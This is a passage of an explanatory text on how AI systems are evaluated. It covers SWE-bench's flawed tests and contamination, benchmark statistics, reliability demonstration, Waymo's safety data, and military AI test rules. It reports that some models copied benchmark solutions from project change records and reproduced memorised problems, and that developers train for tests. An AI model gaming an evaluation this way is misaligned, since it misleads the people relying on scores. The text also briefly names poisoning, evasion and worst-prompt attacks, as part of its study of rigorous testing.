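These counts describe what the papers report, not whether the benchmarks are valid. A benchmark may be valid even if its creators never argued for it, and some of the 53.4% may have argued badly. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which include several of the best-known benchmarks.

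### SWE-bench Verified

The benchmark in Epoch's records illustrates these problems. Researchers built the original SWE-bench from fault reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects and released it in 2023. The model gets one report and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code without seeing the tests that will score its work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the changed code must pass the tests that the old code failed and still pass those that the old code passed. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

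In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the models or the problems were at fault. OpenAI took 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

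- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix with a different function name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description did not ask for. One description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
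- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

Together these make up 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect engineer could score at most 84%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly when the project had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model, GPT-5, to try to elicit memorized details from three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced parts of some descriptions or fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID. These results show that the models had been trained on some of the problems, but not how many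 points this added to their scores.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared SWE-bench scores with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 fixes written by AI agents for three of the benchmark's 12 projects, along with 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before. They were not told who had written each fix. They approved only 68% of the human-written fixes, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests, and the approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score. Some of the rejected fixes were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not solve the reported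 problem.

The study shows that a fix can pass the tests and still not satisfy a maintainer, so a benchmark score of 60% should not lead anyone to expect 60% of a model's fixes to be usable. The gap does not mean that the models were incapable of acceptable work. METR points out that each agent had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review, and that better instructions might remove many of the faults. The models also dated from 2024 and 2025.

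METR's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's on one point. METR had maintainers review fixes that had failed the tests, and they found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only 1 of 27 problems. The results probably differ because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests would be concentrated among those.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. In a comment on the online post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a reader who had separately audited the full set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's higher figure also includes tasks whose tests are so lenient that incomplete fixes pass.

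The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%, so the models must have passed some of the broken tasks, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

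OpenAI traces many of the faults to the origin of the tests. A project's developers write them to check one change, not to recognise every acceptable solution. This is the oracle problem again, even though the output is ordinary code.

### Error bars on a benchmark score

Even a benchmark without these faults has a limited number of questions, so its scores have a margin of error, as the crack detector's did. That 95% margin was 1.96 times the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation. If a model answers 80% of 100 independent questions correctly, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2/100}=0.04$, or 4 percentage points, and the model's accuracy on all questions of this kind could plausibly be from 72% to 88%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

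Related questions make it larger. Suppose the 100 questions come in 20 groups of five, and each group is about the same passage of text. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. If each group has $m$ questions and the results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With $m=5$ and $\rho=0.5$, the factor is about 1.7, which raises the standard error from 4 points to 6.9. The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, so standard errors for its scores may need a similar correction.

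Comparisons between models are usually more precise if both answer the same questions. If one model scored 80% and another 76%, each on its own set of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 5.9 points. If they got those scores on the same 100 questions, with the first model alone correct on seven and the second alone correct on three, the standard error would be 3.1 points. That is still too large to conclude from the 4-point difference that the first model is better.

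NIST's draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, published in early 2026, recommends that evaluators decide what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark, report the uncertainty in their results, and claim only what the results support.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates two quantities that people often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of questions they represent. Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 80 of the 100 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no error bar, but the standard error of its generalized accuracy is still about 4 percentage points.

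NIST recommends estimating these quantities with statistical models that take the difficulty of each question into account. In a simple version, the probability $p_{ij}$ that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\theta_i-d_j$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $d_j$ the question's difficulty. Evaluators fit the formula to the results of many models at once. This can give more precise estimates than a plain average if the formula fits the data well. But generalized accuracy is meaningful only if the questions resemble a random draw from the wider set, and Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark creators draw questions at random.

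More questions would not have closed the 24-point gap METR found between test results and maintainers' judgments. A score of 80% on 500 independent problems has a standard error of 1.8 points, which is far too small to explain the gap.

An average can also hide how often a model fails on a question it is able to answer. Suppose one model always gets the same 90 of 100 questions right, while another has an independent 90% chance of getting each question right on every try. Both score about 90% on a single try. If a question counts only when the model gets it right five times in a row, the first model still scores 90%, but the second scores about 59%. Someone who checks every answer can work with the single-try figure, but a company that runs the same task unattended every day needs consistency.

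### Can a benchmark predict without a theory?

One could object that construct validity does not matter as long as scores predict performance. An employer can find that an entrance exam picks out good recruits without any theory of what the exam measures. Wallach and colleagues mention a version of this objection, that current evaluations "kind of work", and reply that this is no longer enough now that people use the systems in so many real settings. Their reply is convincing only if the predictions fail somewhere.

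The objection has some support. As the previous section described, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and a single factor can account for much of the variation. Epoch uses this pattern in its Capabilities Index, which merges the results of many benchmarks. The method gives each model $i$ one capability number $C_i$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$. The predicted score is

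$$s_{ib}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_i-D_b)}}$$

Nobody has to say what $C$ is a capability for. If one benchmark is flawed, the others can partly make up for it.

The index has also shown some agreement with performance on actual work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the two highest at the time. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The same two models scored highest, averaging 65% each.

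The prediction failed in the next round. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own work and Fable averaged 17 points more. Neither model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. The index could not have predicted the gap, because two models with the same $C$ get the same predicted score on everything. Epoch's tasks come from one small organisation, so the gap might be smaller or reversed elsewhere.

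Breaking the index into parts recovers some of the lost information. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but behind on software engineering, 164 to 167. To calculate a separate index for software engineering, Epoch has to decide which benchmarks measure it, which is a judgement about construct validity.

A high score also does not measure how much of a job a model can do. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. When the index came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. Success rates on paid work have therefore risen along with benchmark scores, but they are still much lower.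 Hong and colleagues give three reasons for such gaps: benchmarks often compare AI systems with earlier systems rather than with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Training for the test is a particular problem for the entrance-exam argument, because an exam can stop predicting job performance once candidates learn to pass it without learning the job.

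Tests that use realistic work can also disagree with one another. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they called it bad at software engineering. Nine days earlier, Epoch had placed it well behind Fable 5.2. Both results may be right, since planning a research project and designing a chip are different jobs. A company choosing between the two models would need to know which test, if either, contains work like its own.

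## Statistical reliability: how much operation supports a safety claim

A test can include the right kind of work and still be too short. If the bridge authority's drone makes 50 flights without crashing, it may be very safe, or it may crash once in 100 flights and have been lucky so far. Engineers can calculate how long a clean record has to be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. For the strictest safety targets, the record needed is far longer than anyone can test.

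### What a clean record shows

Suppose every flight has the same probability $p$ of ending in a crash, whatever happened on earlier flights. The chance of one clean flight is $1-p$, so the chance of $n$ clean flights in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that $p$ is below some limit, the authority needs a run of clean flights so long that a drone exactly at the limit would manage it at most 5% of the time:

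$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

Supporting a crash-rate limit of 1% takes 299 crash-free flights. Supporting a limit of one crash in a million flights takes about three million. The 50 crash-free flights support only a claim that the crash rate is below about 6%. If the authority allows one crash during the test, it needs 473 flights to support the 1% limit.

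The result depends on four assumptions, and a breach of any of them usually makes the record look better than it is.

- **The flights are independent.** If the authority makes ten nearly identical flights on each of 30 days, the 300 flights may be worth little more than 30. Thirty clean flights support a limit of only about 10%.
- **The conditions are realistic.** Flights on calm days reveal little about the crash rate in wind. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another.
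- **Somebody notices every failure.** A crash is obvious, but a missed crack is not. If inspectors notice only half of the failures, 299 apparently clean flights support a limit of 2%, not 1%.
- **The system stays the same.** A repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, so a cautious engineer starts counting again after each change.

### The reliability demanded of aircraft software

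The usual requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion ($10^9$) hours. Littlewood and Strigini thought this reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out what it would take to test for such reliability in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would average about $10^{10}$ hours between failures.

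| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Supporting the claim with 95% confidence would take about three times as long without a single failure. Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure falls to 1.3 years. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't speed up its testing this way.

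Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from an observer's prior belief and update it with evidence. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, the chance that a program will run for another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. The chance of another million is about 0.1%.

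Both papers considered whether other kinds of evidence could fill the gap. One is the record of debugging, since a program should fail less often as its developers remove faults. But developers first remove the faults that show up most often, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the record of one experimental program and estimated that its developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

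Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine the versions' outputs by voting. Three unreliable versions could make a very reliable system if they failed independently, but in experiments their failures were not independent, partly because inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others.

Very reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, but people knew this only after very many switches had been in operation. Before deployment, the options are to accept limited confidence, set a less demanding target or keep the system out of service.

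Some engineers concluded instead that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of $10^{-9}$, regulators are right to certify systems without a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected this. They also said they had not set a fixed limit on what tests can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. By then, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so more of the remaining doubt concerned the test equipment and the oracle.

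Learned models start much further from the target. The National Academies contrast the 5% error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet with the failure rates below $10^{-9}$ expected of critical subsystems. The two figures are in different units, and one wrong answer need not cause an accident, because a car gets many images of the same pedestrian. But successive images are similar, so a detector that misses the pedestrian in one will often miss them in the next, and the extra images reduce the risk less than they would if the errors were independent.

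### How many miles for a driverless car

Cars have a less demanding target than aircraft, because people already accept the risk of human driving. In 2013 about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse:

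$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

This assumes no deaths during the test driving. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. Google's fleet drove 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015.

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 95% chance of failing this test, because that is the chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would still have a 45% chance of failing. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distances needed for fleets that do have accidents.

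| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

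The last row allows a 20% chance that the test misses a real improvement. The distances for injuries are about one-seventieth of those for deaths because injuries are about 70 times as common. Smaller improvements take much more driving to detect. For a 5% reduction in deaths, the required distance rises from 11 billion miles to 215 billion.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them, and recommended simulations, pilot projects and rules that change as evidence comes in. Their figures are also optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock assumed that the death rate for human drivers was known and constant, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

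### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company's published safety data. This is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation, but it does not complete the test for deaths, because Waymo has changed its software many times and its cars drive in a few cities, not on a representative sample of American roads. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and does not report deaths separately.

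The comparison is already possible for injuries. Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes in which somebody was hurt, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected at the human rate. A count of 1,020 typically varies by about 32 through chance, so luck cannot explain the difference. At the 2013 national death rate, the same distance would lead to about three deaths, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about 5% of the time.

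Waymo also counts crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. It recorded about three, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Its researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations show how the software handles mistakes that people make, but not how often it will cause fatal crashes of a kind that people don't cause.

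The size of the reduction depends on the human baseline. Waymo builds its baseline from police records and mileage data for the counties where its cars operate. It counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a single national figure would be misleading in both cities.

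Waymo also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and raises the baseline accordingly. The 32% is a national estimate and may not fit these cities. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Crashes that set off an airbag show an 82% reduction with no such adjustment, so the adjustment is unlikely to be producing the result.

Choosing which humans to compare with is harder. The baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and older cars with fewer safety features. The comparison therefore estimates the effect of replacing average driving with Waymo's cars, but doesn't show whether they are better than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. An insurance-claims study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses the difference in car age. Over 25 million miles,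 Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers, did its own analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counts only crashes in federal reports that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

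The crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. For San Francisco, Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The 35% and 90% figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, so both may be right, but they give very different impressions of the cars.

IIHS accepts that Waymo's cars are safer "on a limited scale". Its main complaint is that companies have to report crashes to the federal government but not mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors. Other analysts, according to Quartz (2026), object that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. This limits the result to such roads but does not undermine it there.

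### The freeway incidents of November 2026

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones and one had tried to get past police who were holding back traffic. The department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Safety problems had now stopped the service in the state twice that year. Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*).

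None of this contradicts the 82%. The comparison leaves out freeways, and Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have counted anyway. Including them might not have changed the result much either, because a dangerous situation can be too rare to affect an average. Suppose one mile in 100,000 runs through a closed work zone, where a car's rate of injury crashes is 1,000 times its average elsewhere. Those miles would add only 1% to its overall rate, or about two injury crashes among some 180 in 271 million miles.

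Data from millions of miles are a good basis for estimating the average crash rate, which a company could reasonably say is what matters to public health. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the US association of state highway safety offices, argued in July that people should judge these cars by such data and not by "a single viral video". But a repeated failure in the same situation, even if it has caused only two crashes, is a different kind of evidence because it points to a fault that the whole fleet probably shares. Human drivers make different mistakes at the same roadworks, whereas cars running the same software are likely to make the same one. The risk grows if the company sends more cars onto freeways, and it cannot be estimated from past mileage on city streets.

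### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before a system goes into service, developers usually know something about it from component tests, simulations or earlier products. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with a record of failure-free operation. But the method requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and no engineer can justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement of belief and uses the least favourable prior consistent with it.

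For example, suppose the bridge authority wants its drone to crash on fewer than one flight in 1,000. Before the trials, its engineers are 90% confident that the rate is at most one in 10,000. They have no view on how the remaining 10% is distributed. The least favourable case is as follows:

1. Put the whole 90% at exactly one in 10,000. Of the rates the engineers consider likely, this is the one at which a clean record is least probable, so a clean record supports it least.
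2. Put the whole 10% just above one in 1,000. This is the unacceptable rate that is hardest to tell from an acceptable one.
3. Update both with the evidence of $n$ clean flights.

The engineers' confidence that the drone meets the target is then at least

$$\frac{0.9\,(1-0.0001)^n}{0.9\,(1-0.0001)^n+0.1\,(1-0.001)^n}$$

Given the engineers' prior belief, the probability that the drone meets the target starts at 90% and rises to 95% after 830 clean flights and 99% after 2,663. Without that belief, the authority would need 2,995 clean flights for 95% confidence. This confidence level means that an unacceptable drone would pass at most 5% of the time, whereas the Bayesian 95% is the probability that the drone meets the target.

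The saving depends on the prior. If the engineers were only 50% confident at the start, they would need 3,270 clean flights, more than with no prior at all. So they have to be able to defend the 90%, perhaps by citing past success with the same methods. For an observer who begins with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that the next project succeeds, after $k$ successes in $k$ projects, as $(k+1)/(k+2)$. Eight earlier drones that all met the one-in-10,000 target would justify 90%, if the new drone is similar enough to them. A newly trained crack detector may not be similar enough to earlier ones, even if its developers used the same procedure as before.

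The method doesn't make the aircraft target practical to demonstrate either. An engineer who is 90% sure that a system fails at most once in ten billion hours would still need about 830 million failure-free hours to be 95% sure that it meets the requirement of at most one failure in a billion hours. The worst-case calculation is conservative only about the prior, and still assumes independent flights, realistic conditions, reliable detection of failures and an unchanged drone.

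### Rare failures of language models

A chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day and gives a dangerous answer in one out of ten million will give ten dangerous answers a day. To show that the rate is no higher than this, testers would have to run and check 30 million conversations without finding a dangerous answer. They can reduce this number in several ways, but each replaces some of the testing with assumptions.

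One way to reduce the amount of testing needed is to test where failures are likely. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 concerns medicine doses for children. Testers sample 2,000 of these and find four dangerous answers, a rate of 0.2%. This equals two dangerous answers about children's doses per ten million conversations of all kinds. Testers would have needed about 20 million randomly chosen conversations to expect four such answers. With only four failures, the true rate could plausibly be from about a quarter of the estimate to two and a half times as high. The estimate also excludes dangerous answers on other subjects, so it will understate the overall rate if the model gives dangerous answers on a subject that nobody thought to sample.

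Testers with access to a model's internal probabilities can also calculate the probability of a failure that has not appeared in testing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of the ten tokens in a forbidden sentence has a probability of 0.2, the model will produce the sentence about once in ten million attempts, and the tester can find this with one calculation. But a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways, and the calculation covers only the wording that the tester chose. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the tester also has to average over many possible lines of reasoning.

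These probabilities vary so much from one prompt to another that a few prompts may account for most of the risk. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood, offers a way to predict how likely the worst prompts are to produce a dangerous answer. Suppose the highest probability of a dangerous answer is one in 100 million among 100 prompts, one in ten million among 1,000, and one in a million among 10,000. If the pattern continues, the highest probability among ten million prompts will be one in 1,000.

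Testers can check such a forecast by fitting the pattern to a small sample and comparing its predictions with the results from a larger one. A good match at 100,000 prompts is some reason to trust the forecast at a million, but less at ten million. The forecast also assumes that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the tested ones. This may be roughly true of ordinary users' prompts for a while, but it is not true of attackers' prompts, because attackers search for the worst prompt, and once one of them publishes a prompt that works, thousands of others can copy it.

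## Operational testing: the system with its users in realistic conditions

An estimated failure rate is only as realistic as the test conditions, which for most AI systems include people. In an operational test, users therefore work with limited time and imperfect inputs, and in military tests someone plays the enemy. Testers who did not help build the system judge the results. The bridge authority's drone failed at this stage because of rain and tired inspectors. A real system for detecting eye disease had similar problems in Thailand.

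### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and, without timely treatment, cause blindness. Nurses in Thai clinics photograph diabetic patients' retinas, and used to send the photographs to eye specialists and wait weeks for results. Google developed a learned model that could grade a photograph within minutes and had matched specialists' accuracy in earlier tests. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the model.

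In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) because their quality was too low. Google had deliberately made it strict, since a wrong grade for a blurred photograph could leave a patient untreated. But a good photograph requires wide pupils, and only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that nurses could darken to widen patients' pupils. Some nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images they could read themselves.

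A patient whose image the system rejected had to see a specialist at another hospital on another day. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in the study because they feared causing needless trips. The system also depended on the clinics' internet connections. At one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100.

A test on clear photographs reveals none of this, and rejected images can cause more needless referrals than wrong grades do. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients are healthy and the model wrongly refers 5% of the healthy patients whose images it grades. If it graded everyone, it would send 45 healthy people to a specialist. If it rejected the images of 21% of patients and referred them all, it would send 189 healthy people because of poor photographs and another 36 because of wrong grades. The total would be 225, five times as many,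 with the same error rate on the images it grades.

The number of needless trips is unknown because the 21% is a share of images, not patients. The study by Beede and colleagues also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether patients were worse off than under the old arrangement, with its long waits.

### A controlled test of people using chatbots

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the UK. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use.

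| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Language models given the scenarios directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with a language model did no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms when they described the case. The models named a relevant condition in most conversations, but participants often failed to include it in their final answers.

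The study also included two cheaper substitutes for human participants: medical exam questions and conversations with simulated patients played by another language model. The models' results on neither predicted how poorly the real users would do. This is strong evidence for testing with people. However, the participants were acting out other people's symptoms, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but finding out would require repeating the test.

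### What US military testers judge

The US military has some of the most detailed written rules for operational testing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets out the general ones. The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has testers judge a system by several qualities, including these three:

- Operational effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions.
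- Operational suitability is the degree to which the unit can keep the system working satisfactorily in the field. It covers reliability, maintenance, safety, training and ease of use, among other things.
- Survivability is the degree to which the system and its users can survive an attack and resume the mission. The attack may be a missile, but it may also be radio jamming or a cyberattack.

Effectiveness is a property of the unit and its equipment together. A reconnaissance drone that spots every vehicle is ineffective if its operators get the alerts too late to act on them. The Thai clinics' lack of dark rooms and internet connections counts as a problem of suitability.

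The initial operational test of a major weapon takes place before full production and must use trained operators and equipment representative of what the forces will receive. The manufacturer's employees may take part only as far as they would in real operations. Otherwise, an engineer could restart a frozen program for the operator and hide a problem that soldiers would face alone.

Each military department has a test agency that reports directly to the head of its service. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sits above these agencies. Congress created it in 1983 to oversee the tests of selected weapon programs and report to lawmakers. These reporting lines give testers much of the managerial independence that the Shuttle committee described. Their financial independence is weaker, because each weapon program's manager has to provide the resources for that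 program's tests.

### The 2024 manual for AI systems

In December 2024 the Department of Defense issued separate rules for AI. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and distinguishes four kinds of dataset.

| Dataset | Who uses it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers | To train the model, never to judge its operational performance |
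| Validation | Developers | To tune the model during development |
| Test | Developers and testers | To measure what the finished model can and cannot do |
| Independent test | Testers only | To judge how the model performs in operational conditions |

The independent test data must not overlap with the other three sets, and testers must not share it with the developers. It should represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include examples unlike those in training. An independent set for the Thai clinics would have contained blurred photographs taken in bright rooms.

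Withholding the test data stops developers from training on it, but this protection weakens each time testers report which cases a model failed, because the developers learn something about the hidden data. The manual lets testers make the independent set more comprehensive over time, which helps only if they add cases faster than developers learn about the old ones.

Besides testing the model alone, testers must examine how it interacts with the other components and with its users. For example, they should check whether compressing the model to fit a smaller computer has changed its behaviour. They must also assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, even when it operates outside the conditions it was expected to handle, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time.

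The manual prescribes no particular experiment for this, but one option is to insert false alerts at known times. Suppose ten operators of a reconnaissance drone each receive four false alerts during a long shift, two early and two late. They catch 18 of the 20 early ones and 12 of the 20 late ones. The overall rate is 75%, but it falls from 90% early in the shift to 60% late, which may be due to tiredness. With 40 alerts, the margin of error on the overall rate is at least 13 percentage points, and probably more because results from the same operator are related.

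Workload is harder to measure. The manual calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, but according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), surveys are often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue and frustration. Surveys, like benchmarks, need construct validity. Operators who have never used a better system may rate a tiring one as normal.

Adversaries are also part of the test conditions. Testers must include data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data used to build or test a model; evasion, in which an attacker designs inputs to fool it; and attempts to extract information from the model by questioning it. Random tests are a poor guide to such attacks, for the same reason that they cannot predict what attackers will find in a chatbot.

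Testing continues after the system enters service. Each program needs a monitoring plan and a list of conditions that trigger new tests, such as a new sensor or a change in the threat. Testers have to help detect when incoming data begin to differ from earlier data, and support reverting to an older version of the model if the current one performs badly. Continuing to test in service partly answers the National Academies' objection to a sharp division between phases of testing.

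The manual leaves the most difficult numbers for each program to set. It gives no minimum size for the independent dataset, no general pass mark, and no rule for how large a change to a model must be before old test results no longer apply. Such numbers would be hard to justify for every system, but without them a program under pressure to finish can choose numbers that are easy to meet.

### What the manual excludes

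The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the crack detector did. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, or to generative AI, which includes language models. The department planned to extend it to both once their test procedures had matured. In July 2026 the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the December 2024 version with no recorded changes. DOT&E had promised in March to overhaul test policy and manuals in general.

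A language model in a weapon system must still be tested, because the general instruction applies to systems the department acquires, but testers have no AI-specific procedure for it. Leaving out unproven methods is defensible, since a formal procedure could create false confidence, but it means the most detailed rules omit the kind of AI that the department is now distributing most widely.

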